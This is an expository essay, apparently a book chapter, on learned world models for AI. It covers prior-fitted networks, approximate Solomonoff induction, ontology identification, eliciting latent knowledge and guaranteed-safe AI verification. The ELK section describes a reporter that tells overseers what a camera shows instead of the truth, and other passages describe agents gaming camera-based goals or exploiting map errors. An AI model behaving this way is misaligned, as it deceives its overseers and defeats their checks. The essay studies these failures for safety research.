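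Inspection depends on what the developer publishes. Hollmann and colleagues give the types of function, the sources of noise and the method for drawing graphs, while the TabPFN-3.5 report covers its generator in one paragraph that mostly refers to earlier versions. Even with a complete description, some consequences would be hard to foresee. In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) note that the standard theory assumes the visible columns carry no information about the rule that produces the answers. In a generator like TabPFN's they can, because the same graph produces the columns and the answers. The network may then use even rows without answers as evidence about the rule. If the true process lies outside the prior, the network may explain the visible columns better but predict the answers worse.

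Misspecification is also a problem for networks that estimate treatment effects. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) finds that a mismatch between the generator and the real process can systematically bias their estimates.

A broad prior can sometimes prevent this. Suppose an insurer knows how many accidents each of n drivers had last year and wants to estimate each driver's underlying rate. The best estimate depends on how rates vary among drivers, which the insurer doesn't know. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) study this kind of problem in *Universal priors*, using a simple generator that picks a few possible rates at random, gives them random weights and draws every driver's rate from that list. They prove that, for any true distribution of rates below a known maximum, the Bayesian estimate under this prior is nearly as good as one made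 with knowledge of that distribution. The extra squared error shrinks roughly as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better.

It works because data from many drivers concentrate the posterior near the true distribution, even if the generator would almost never produce exactly that distribution. The result is encouraging, but it covers one family of problems and assumes the network has learned the Bayesian estimate accurately. The amount of training data the proof requires grows faster than any fixed power of n.

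### What a transformer can compute

Even with a good generator, the network must be able to do the calculation. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, studied this for Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is known. They worked out by hand a set of weights that makes a transformer compute the posterior predictive, with each attention layer improving on the previous layer's estimate.

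For example, suppose an unknown quantity has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument measures it with noise of variance 0.25. After a reading of 10, the Bayesian forecast for the next reading is 10 / 1.25 = 8. The transformer starts from a guess of 0. Each layer adds a fraction of the gap between the reading and the guess, and also pulls the guess slightly towards zero. If the fraction is 0.5, the guesses after the first four layers are 5, 6.9, 7.6 and 7.8, and each layer cuts the error to 37.5% of its previous value. Other parts of the same layers compute the forecast's variance in a similar way, and a small network at the end converts the mean and variance into probabilities for the bins. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the width of the bins and the accuracy of the final conversion.

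With five readings of 10, the right answer is about 9.5, but with the same weights the five corrections add up, so the guess jumps to 25, then to about −16, and then swings ever more widely. Normalised attention prevents this by dividing by the total weight of the examples, and the guesses become 5, 7.4 and 8.5. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on 64 to 128 examples. Outside that range, the errors rose sharply without normalisation but stayed stable with it up to 200 examples, the largest number in that test.

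Larger sets of examples still need more layers. In the simplified construction, a number of layers proportional to the number of examples is enough, though trained networks are more flexible and may need fewer. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared trained networks with a reference posterior predictive under a realistic prior. The networks generally matched it very well. Some errors persisted even in larger models, especially in situations that were rare under the prior, and networks from separate training runs disagreed with each other. Averaging the forecasts of several networks helped. Users could also treat disagreement between networks as a sign that a forecast is unreliable, although networks that share a generator may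 all make the same mistake.

### Solomonoff's error bound

TabPFN's generator covers tables. A generator for Solomonoff induction would cover every process that a computer can simulate. The attraction is a bound on the total error of the ideal predictor:

Σ E[ Σ (M(x | past) − μ(x | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2.

Here μ is the true process, and μ(x | past) is the true probability that the next symbol is x. M(x | past) is Solomonoff's forecast, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process in bits. The inner sum covers the possible symbols, and the outer sum covers infinitely many steps. E is the average over the sequences the process could produce.

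The predictor's total expected squared error over the whole future has a fixed bound, which is proportional to the complexity of the process. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 693. If the symbols are bits, a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, 0.01 for each possible symbol, so the predictor can expect to make fewer than 35,000 errors of that size or larger, even if the sequence never ends. The bound doesn't limit when they happen, so one could come after a billion good forecasts.

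### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks towards this ideal. In principle, the training data are easy to generate. If coin flips choose the bits of a program for a universal computer, any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, which is its weight in the Solomonoff prior. In practice, some programs never stop and others print for ever. The researchers used a minimal language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. Few random programs are interesting, so they also changed the sampling to produce 137 times as many interesting ones, and proved that such a change can keep the prior universal.

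The researchers compared transformers, LSTMs, simpler recurrent networks, and two versions of the recurrent network with added memory, one with a stack and the other with a tape. They tested each in three sizes. For a test with a known answer, they also trained the networks on sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The largest transformer matched the exact Bayesian predictor, and the largest LSTM came close.

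On the random programs, larger networks did better, and longer programs were harder to predict. The researchers could not compute the exact Solomonoff forecast, so they could only compare the networks with a loose upper limit on its loss, based on the programs that had generated the data. All the networks had a loss below this limit.

Further experiments tested whether these skills carried over to new tasks. On 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, transformers trained only on random programs were slightly more accurate than guessing. LSTMs transferred best to the sequences of dependent bits. This is evidence that random programs contain some reusable patterns, but these networks are still far from being general learners.

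The transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256, while LSTMs did better. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the cause may be the fixed code these transformers used for each position, since their training included no codes for positions above 256. If so, the failure might be fairly easy to fix.

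### Which guarantees survive approximation?

Solomonoff's bound applies to the exact predictor, which a trained network can at best approximate. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) work out what guarantee remains for such a network. They assume that its expected loss over a whole sequence drawn from the training prior is at most η bits above the exact predictor's.

If the test tasks come from the same prior, the average total squared error rises by at most ln 2 × η, so an excess loss of η = 0.01 bits adds less than 0.007.

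The guarantee for an individual task is much weaker. If the prior gives a task the probability w, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about log(1/w). The network's total error is at most log(1/w) + η/w, up to a constant. Under a universal prior, w is roughly 2^−K, where K is the task's Kolmogorov complexity, so the second term is roughly η × 2^K and doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

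Li and Teng prove that this term is unavoidable by constructing a bad predictor. They take a task that always produces the same sequence and find an opening stretch to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability, say one in a million. Their predictor guesses at random for the 10,000 bits after that opening and copies the ideal predictor everywhere else. Random guessing adds at most one bit of loss per step, and the opening comes up only once in a million sequences, so the average added loss is at most 0.01 bits. On the chosen task, however, the opening always comes up, so the predictor makes 10,000 useless forecasts with a total squared error of 5,000. The ideal predictor's total error on a task with a prior probability of one in a million is at most about 14.

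Most practical cases lie between the average and the worst case. Suppose that no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. Compared with the ideal predictor for the new mixture of tasks, the average error then rises by at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

The table gives this limit for η = 0.01.

| Tasks in use | Limit on the added squared error |
|---|---|
| Same mixture as in training | 0.007 |
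| No task more than 100 times as common | 9 |
| No task more than 10,000 times as common | 130 |
| Only one task, with a prior probability of one in a million | 7,600 |

The pattern fits what Hülskamp and colleagues observed, since their networks also did worst in rare situations. Average scores are therefore poor evidence of safety, because a network can score almost perfectly on average and still fail completely on a rare task. The result also suggests a remedy. If a designer devotes a fraction λ of the training data to an important family of tasks, the limit for that family depends on η/λ, however rare the family was before. The limit for everything else gets slightly weaker.

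The condition on η is hard to meet because it covers the whole sequence. The Qwen2.5 models that Chlon and colleagues tested on coin flips would exceed a total of 0.01 bits in a single step. If the excess loss per step never shrinks, both η and the bound grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

A network trained on finite data may give zero probability to an event that never came up in training, and if the event can happen, the expected excess loss is infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the gap in squared error. The expected gap is then at most the sum of three terms: the error of the best network the architecture allows, the error from imperfect training, and a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. More data can remove only the third term. Li and Teng don't estimate how fast it shrinks, which depends on the prior and the length of the sequences,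 so an engineer can't use the result to decide how much data to collect. The result also applies only to test sequences of the same length as those in training, so it doesn't explain why the transformers failed on longer sequences.

### How far does this apply to real systems?

A network can approximate Solomonoff induction, but the approximation is hard to check because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. The training loss is the ideal predictor's loss plus the network's excess loss, η, and nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's loss. A low training loss therefore doesn't reveal how small η is, and the guarantees depend on η. For Gaussian processes, by contrast, an inspector can compute the exact forecast and compare it with the network's. Stopping programs early also removes from the prior any pattern that takes longer than the cutoff to compute.

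The choice of programming language matters more for an approximate predictor than for an exact one. If switching languages changes the length of every program by at most c bits, the ideal predictor's bound changes in proportion to c. Li and Teng show that for an approximate predictor, the effect of η can grow by a factor of 4^c. This factor is about a million for c = 10, and a realistic translator between two languages would be much longer than 10 bits. A designer can sensibly choose a language, or a way of sampling programs, that makes useful patterns common, but this puts the designer's assumptions about the world back into the generator. The prior's breadth may also be a drawback, since some researchers argue that a universal prior would include manipulative hypotheses.

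The most capable general-purpose learners of 2026 were first trained on human text and code, not random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept that this is an advantage, because people write about the tasks they care about, while a random program is very unlikely to resemble such a task. They also suggest that language models' ability to learn from a prompt could be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. Young and Witbrock propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of predicting sequences. They note that transformers can in principle emulate any program, but cite evidence that trained ones struggle with tasks that need more than a small, fixed memory.

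*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low loss is compatible with Solomonoff induction but isn't evidence that a model weights programs by their length, because any competent predictor exploits statistical regularities. This seems right, and it means that Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't carry over to a language model just because the model predicts well.

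Grau-Moya and colleagues propose adding random programs to existing datasets. Li and Teng's result gives a reason to expect some benefit, because the mixture gives every computable process at least a small share of the training. But a process of complexity K would have a share of 2^−K, which is so small for complex processes that the guarantee would mean little in practice.

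## Can a learned world model be put in terms people can read?

A learner with a broad prior can find descriptions of the world that its designer never thought of. This makes it more adaptable than a hand-coded system but harder to instruct, because people write goals and safety rules in their own concepts. The rule "Don't let a ceramic cup fall on a hard floor" is easy to add to the rule-based kitchen robot, which already has categories for ceramic cups and hard floors. A robot that learned from video might predict breakages just as well using thousands of numbers, none of which corresponds to "ceramic" or "floor". To give this robot the same rule, the designer has to find those concepts inside the learned model, a task called ontology identification, or get the learner to produce a model that people can read.

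### Diamonds without carbon atoms

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem with a deliberately simple goal, asking how someone could program an agent with vast computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Unlike happiness, diamond has a precise definition, because its amount is just the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

The essay *ontology identification* gives an example of what could go wrong. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms, in which the number 6 stands for carbon. The agent's utility function scores each outcome by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

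Then experiments reveal atomic nuclei and quantum effects. None of the agent's hypotheses is true, which is a case of misspecification. Its best explanation is that the universe contains an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer, and it is hard to predict what it would then do in the real one.

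A sensible agent would instead decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and carry on. According to the essay, nobody had a general formula for updating a goal in this way. Some cases also have no purely factual answer. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't specify whether it counts. The essay compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since someone who knew everything about chimpanzees' brains would still have to decide how much to care about them. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to work out what "programmers" refers to in its new model.

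If the agent could consider every possible program, as in Solomonoff induction, it would not be stuck with false physics. But a program that predicts the camera's output can store its picture of the world in any format, so there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. A goal about the camera's output is easy to define, but the agent could achieve it by showing itself pictures of diamonds. As a compromise, the essay suggests restricting the hypotheses to causal models, so that a goal can refer to whatever causes the pictures. This may fail if the best causal model simulates some other program whose parts have no obvious meaning.

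The physics in this example is unrealistic, but according to the essay, the same problem is likely to arise much earlier in practice, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Translating a goal

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to translate goals automatically. In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells, so its goal refers to a world that doesn't exist.

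De Blanc's method looks for two maps, one from the new cells to the old cells and one back. Each map can divide a cell's probability among several cells in the other model. To test a pair of maps, the method translates a new cell into old ones, uses the old model to predict the effect of a step, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should give similar predictions of what the agent will see. De Blanc measured the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and searched for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

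The best maps from ten searches matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. Each new cell's value is the average of the old values, weighted by the map. The right end of the new corridor gets a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as hoped. If the old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

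This works because the two corridors have almost the same structure. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

People on AI safety forums later discussed how accurate such a map would have to be. An AI could avoid the map by judging its plans with a human's model of the world, but it would then miss anything that model leaves out. If a plan used nanotechnology that the human model didn't include, the model would predict that the plan did very little. With a map, the AI could use its own better predictions, but its search for good plans would also tend to find the map's mistakes. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that the map rates as the best possible outcome. A person trying a few hundred plans would probably never encounter one, but an AI comparing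 a hundred million would find about a hundred and rank them at the top of its list.

Some concepts may also be much harder to map than diamonds. Human autonomy, for example, depends partly on what people value. A concept like that may not help a learner predict anything, and the learner would then be unlikely to represent it.

### What would the system report?

If a learned model contains the relevant facts in some form, a designer could try to train it to answer questions about them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. But a video could still look good if the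 actions replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the video correctly.

The designers therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" During training, they can give it correct answers only for cases that people understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would give the same answers in those cases. One, the direct translator, finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and converts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe.

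| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two rows, both reporters have the same loss, and training could produce either. Better predictions don't help, because both reporters use the same predictor and differ only in what they do with its calculations. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

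Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But as the predictor grows, the translation can become more complicated while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor works with individual atoms, for example, even answering "Is there a diamond in the room?" requires a long calculation. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical on camera. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that randomises its answers.

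These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it would fail, so they haven't shown that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. They also think an AI is unlikely to reason in terms of a deeply different physics. They worry more about networks whose calculations are too messy for any short explanation.

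### A built-in model of people

A designer could instead code the most important concepts by hand and let the system learn the rest. A safety rule could then refer to a hand-coded model of people. AI safety researchers have argued online about whether a learner would keep using such a model.

The sceptic in this debate imagined a robot that starts with labelled concepts and adds its own unlabelled ones, such as a chess tactic it just thought of or a piece of styrofoam stuck to its leg. The robot might apply the hand-coded model of people too widely and weigh human welfare against the "welfare" of teddy bears. It might also learn a better model of people from scratch, the way it would learn about a complicated machine. It would then stop using the hand-coded model, and any concern for people that depended on that model would no longer affect its decisions.

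Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the hand-coded model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each choice a person makes, while the learned model assigns 0.6. After 100 choices, the odds in favour of the learned model have grown by a factor of 1.2^100, or about 80 million. Even if the designer had initially favoured the hand-coded model by a million to one, the learned model would now be about 80 times as probable as the hand-coded one.

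Another researcher replied that engineers routinely combine hand-written and learned parts. They can draw a causal graph with a few large parts, write some of the relationships by hand, and train networks to fill in the rest. The brain may be a precedent. Evolution has fixed the broad wiring of the visual cortex, and that wiring acts as a prior, but the connection strengths could start out random. The researcher also argued that engineers can add some safety features by changing the graph, without decoding the learned parts.

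This reply shows that built-in structure can last, because learning doesn't rewire a fixed graph. But broad wiring does little to determine what any learned pattern means, so the robot may still represent people outside the part labelled "people". If the designer forces the robot to use the hand-coded model for every decision about people, the model's errors become permanent.

Another suggestion was to give human actions their own input channel. If a person controls the system through a keyboard, for example, it can treat every keystroke as a deliberate human action without identifying people in its world model. This neatly solves part of the problem, but the system would be misled if someone else took over the keyboard or manipulated the person using it.

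### Bayesian inference over readable sentences

*Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (Saparov and Mitchell, 2021) describes a learner whose entire world model is in a readable language. The model, called a theory, is a set of axioms in higher-order logic, which can describe sets and properties as well as individual objects. Saparov and Mitchell assume each sentence the system reads comes from a theory, a proof that derives a statement from the theory, and a grammar that turns the statement into English. The system works backwards from the sentence to axioms that would explain it. If it reads "Bob is a mammal", it can add that as an axiom or derive it from "Bob is a cat" and "every cat is a mammal".

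The prior favours small theories by reusing axioms. When it adds the tenth axiom, for example, there is only about a 1% chance that it generates a new one instead of repeating one of the first nine. There are too many theories to list, so the system samples from the posterior. It proposes a small change, such as replacing "this is a square" with a general rule about rectangles and rhombuses, then calculates how much the change raises or lowers the theory's probability. It is more likely to accept changes that raise it.

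Saparov and Mitchell tested the system on 5,270 questions about short passages on birds and electric circuits. In one passage, a circuit is complete if it has a switch that is on, and also if it has no switch. The switch is on. In classical logic the circuit must be complete, because it either has the switch or it doesn't. Intuitionistic logic doesn't assume this, so the answer is "unknown", which matches the test's label. The system scored 93% with classical logic and 100% with intuitionistic logic, while two neural networks scored 92% and 99%. The networks had trained on other parts of the same dataset, and the system on 55 hand-labelled sentences and short lists of words.

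On 600 harder questions about invented places, the system scored 43%, while a neural question-answering system scored 34%. It could not parse about a fifth of this material and failed all 30 questions that required counting. The systems it was compared with were much weaker than today's language models, so its lead is not evidence that the approach would outperform current models. The results do show that Bayesian inference over a readable theory can work on a small scale.

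Saparov and Mitchell had to write most of the grammar by hand, which they found tedious. The system also slows down as its theory grows, because it has to keep the whole theory consistent and wastes time on changes that have nothing to do with the question. Cyc avoided the consistency problem by using contexts, but people had to write them.

### World models written as programs

Language models can now do much of this writing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes Python functions that determine how actions change the world and which results earn a reward. The finished program runs without the language model, so using it takes little computation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can also inspect, rerun and verify the program separately from the model that wrote it.

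*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a simple test of this approach. A language model received the rules of a game and some sample play, and wrote a program that computes the result of every move. The researchers had it refine the program until its predictions were 100% accurate. An ordinary search algorithm then used the program to look ahead and choose moves. In Connect Four, this combination won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves directly. All the paper's experiments together cost about $2 in language model fees.

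The result suggests that a model may be able to write down the rules of a game better than it can play it. But Connect Four has short, exact rules, and the language model was given them in words. The perfect accuracy also applies only to the moves the researchers checked. If the program is wrong about a rare position, a search may still reach that position and choose a bad move. The paper therefore treats accurate prediction and good play as separate questions.

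A kitchen has no rulebook, so a learner would have to infer the program from observations. *PoE-World* (2025) argues that systems like WorldCoder struggle beyond simple grid worlds because they search for one large program that explains everything. PoE-World instead combines many small programs. Each gives probabilities for what will happen next, and the system multiplies them and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if a program about materials gives a falling cup a 0.8 chance of breaking and another about heights gives it 0.6, the products are 0.48 for breaking and 0.08 for surviving, so the combined chance of breaking is about 0.86. The paper reports that the system learned models useful for planning in complex Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, from a brief demonstration.

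*One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a related system that learns from a single episode of exploration without a given goal. The system proposes small laws about how the world behaves and adjusts each law's weight to fit what it observed.

These methods work best when the world's state is already in symbols, such as the positions of pieces on a board. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) uses such programs to generate training data for language models, and leaves tasks that start from raw pixels to learned networks. A kitchen robot would therefore probably still need a network to decide which pixels are a cup, and people could not read that part.

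### Compressing the world into readable code

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a much more ambitious plan to compress a huge and varied dataset into a world model written in a symbolic language. The model would contain enough knowledge to help solve major scientific problems, including AI alignment, but would have no goals of its own. Reading it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at the same time, which is hard but doesn't require a philosophical breakthrough.

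The plan relies on the natural-abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world's structure makes some high-level concepts useful to almost any learner. In Ruthenis's version, the low-level parts of a system are roughly independent of each other once the high-level facts are known. For example, if one cup in the kitchen survives a fall, the next is more likely to survive too, but only because they are made of the same material. Once the robot knows the material, it learns nothing more about the next cup from seeing one fall. Material is a natural abstraction because it captures what the cups have in common. It also saves space, because a description of a thousand cups can state the material once.

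Ruthenis would measure the length of the world model in a familiar language such as Python. If Python turned out to be a poor language for describing the universe, the process could define a better one, but the definition would count toward the total length. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps, each of which a person could follow. A neural network would be a much longer alternative because the process would have to write out every weight. The chain of steps would let readers follow changes of ontology, like the diamond maker's discovery of nuclei, from familiar concepts to new ones.

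Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed, and Ruthenis thinks this is because the space of such models is very hard to search. The compression process could therefore use any method to find the model, including neural networks, as long as the resulting model was symbolic. Ruthenis also takes human thought as evidence that a readable world model is possible, since people understand an economy or a body by breaking it into parts. This is only partial evidence, because people can't fully explain how they recognise a face or keep their balance.

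The plan is at an early stage. Ruthenis considers the theory of how to learn a single abstraction well developed, but there is no formal theory yet of how to recognise a known abstraction in new data, such as the same object seen from another angle. Ruthenis has barely started on the problem of automatically dividing raw data into sets that share a structure. In 2025, Ruthenis optimistically estimated that the whole project would take three to five years.

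It is also doubtful that the shortest description would be readable. When programmers compete to write the shortest code, the results are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of this but thinks engineers could deal with it. A more serious difficulty is that a model can be short without containing the concepts people need. Christiano and colleagues point out that the laws governing atoms may be simple even though a model of a room would contain an enormous number of atoms. Someone could understand every law in such a model and still not know how to find the diamond.

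### Does readable code stay understandable?

Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions are all in a readable language, but reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take 250 years. Good organisation would help a lot, because a reader could go straight to the part about cups. Engineers already maintain programs that no single person has read in full, but they can usually rely on tests and on colleagues who know what each part is for. With a machine-written model, there might be no one who knows what each part is for.

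A model made of small, readable parts can still be hard to understand as a whole. In PoE-World, a person can read each program, but a forecast depends on the product of all the programs that apply. Names can also mislead. If a language model calls a variable "diamond_is_safe", a reader still has to check whether it tracks the diamond or only the camera's view of it. This check is easier in code than in a network, because the reader can trace how the program calculates the variable. Code also makes it possible to prove things about the program. AI systems could do much of the reading, but people would then need a reason to trust their reports, which brings back the problem of the vault.

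According to the natural-abstraction hypothesis, systems that learn independently tend to arrive at similar concepts. If this is true, a learned model would probably have something close to "cup" or "diamond", and the definitions in a machine-written program would be more likely to match what readers expect. If the hypothesis is false, a learner might predict well with concepts that have no human equivalent, and forcing it to use readable ones could make its predictions worse. Some researchers also doubt that a trained network has a single ontology to find, because it may have no clear boundary between describing a situation and reasoning about it.

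The hypothesis matters most for concepts that help with prediction. It gives less reason to expect that a learner would represent autonomy as people understand it, and it wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It also wouldn't ensure that a reporter is honest, because a human simulator could understand exactly what a diamond is and still answer based on what the camera shows.

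## What can be proved when the world model is written down?

People can check a readable world model for mistakes. If the model is also mathematically precise, a computer can prove that an action is safe in every situation the model allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such proofs to control powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

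The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. The verifier checks each output against both and produces either a proof that the output meets the specification or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Only outputs that pass can affect the world. The AI can be a huge network with unreadable weights, because the proof is about its outputs.

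### One decision by a water heater

Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a tank of water that must stay below 50 degrees. Every minute, the network proposes a power setting u, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). Engineers have measured the equipment and written a world model with four lines:

- The thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 degrees.
- A minute at power u heats the water by between 2u and 3u degrees.
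- Once the heater is off, heat left in its metal adds at most another u degrees.
- The tank loses between 0 and 1 degree a minute to the room.

The heater has been off for a while, the thermometer reads 46, and the network proposes full power. The verifier uses the worst case on every line. The water may already be at 46.5 degrees, and a minute at full power could bring it to 49.5, which is still allowed. But leftover heat could then take it to 50.5 even if the heater switched off at once, so the verifier rejects the proposal. The network then proposes half power. This passes because the worst case is now 46.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 48.5, and that sum is a proof anyone can check.

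An approved setting always leaves a way out, because switching the heater off will keep the water below 50. If the network's next proposal fails, the system switches the heater off. Each minute therefore begins in a state where the fallback works, and the water never reaches 50 as long as the model is right. (In later minutes, the verifier also has to count heat left over from the minute before.)

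### Vague but never wrong

An engineer could have written a more exact model using averages. Suppose full power adds 2.5 degrees, leftover heat adds 0.8 and the tank loses 0.4. The forecast is then 46 + 2.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 48.9, and the verifier would approve full power. This forecast would be nearly right on most days, but if the thermometer read low, the heater ran hot and the tank lost no heat, the water could still reach 50.5.

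The model with ranges is a sound over-approximation, which means that whenever the real tank can move from one state to another, the model allows a move between the corresponding states. The model also allows some moves the real tank can't make. These extra moves can make the verifier reject a safe action, but they can't make it approve a dangerous one.

A vaguer model, though, limits what the verifier can approve. With a reading of 46, the verifier approves any power below 0.875. If the thermometer were accurate only to within 3 degrees, the limit would be 0.25. If it were accurate only to within 4 degrees, the verifier could not approve anything, because the water might already be at 50.

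The model gives a range for the rate of heat loss but doesn't specify how likely each rate is, so the verifier has to allow for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. A model of the tank could allow for someone opening the tap at any moment, without predicting when they will.

The model may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the chance that the model fails is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the heater's model has a one in a million chance of failing each minute, a flawless proof guarantees only a 59% chance of safety over the 525,600 minutes in a year. At one in a billion, the figure is 99.95%.

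### Levels of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of their levels.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics |
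| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: sampling that would cover every case if it ran for ever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5 for world models is a special case with no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A level 8 verifier can stop early and still calculate how much it has not covered. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

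Even a perfect verifier, when combined with an unreadable simulator, proves only that the action is safe in the simulator. This is a problem for engineers because learned world models can be very good at predicting what comes next, but they usually don't represent the conditions under which a safety claim holds, such as how much fog a car's sensors can tolerate (Zou, 2026, *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*).

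### Proofs about the model and failures in the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical objects. Engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they didn't prove that the lander would touch down safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

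Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification but would rather safety researchers list the dangers and study them directly.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model. It argues that a sound over-approximation still supports conclusions about the world, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions that could be wrong. A written model at least makes those assumptions explicit. A monitor can also compare the model with new measurements. If the tank's thermometer reading rises by 5 degrees in a minute, which the model rules out, the system can switch to a cautious backup.

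Moving the problem helps with the water tank, since four ranges are much easier to test than a neural network. It helps less when nobody knows the ranges. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to model, but three extra springs were a good enough substitute for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann notes, nobody has certified how inaccurate the springs can be, so there is no proof that the model is sound, even though it is useful.

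One critic in the discussion of Ammann's post had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper. The critic thought it absurd to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. But the objection about feasibility is hard to dismiss without an example of a useful sound over-approximation for a complicated physical system.

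### Unknown starting conditions

Even a perfect model must be given the current state of the world. Dickson doubts that anyone could measure that state for the systems that matter most. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that only precise predictions need complete starting data. The verifier for the water tank doesn't have the exact temperature, but a reading accurate to within half a degree is enough because an error that small at the start stays small. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly, and the range of possible outcomes soon becomes too wide to be useful. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for areas that are well understood and not dominated by chaos, such as electrical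 grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots.

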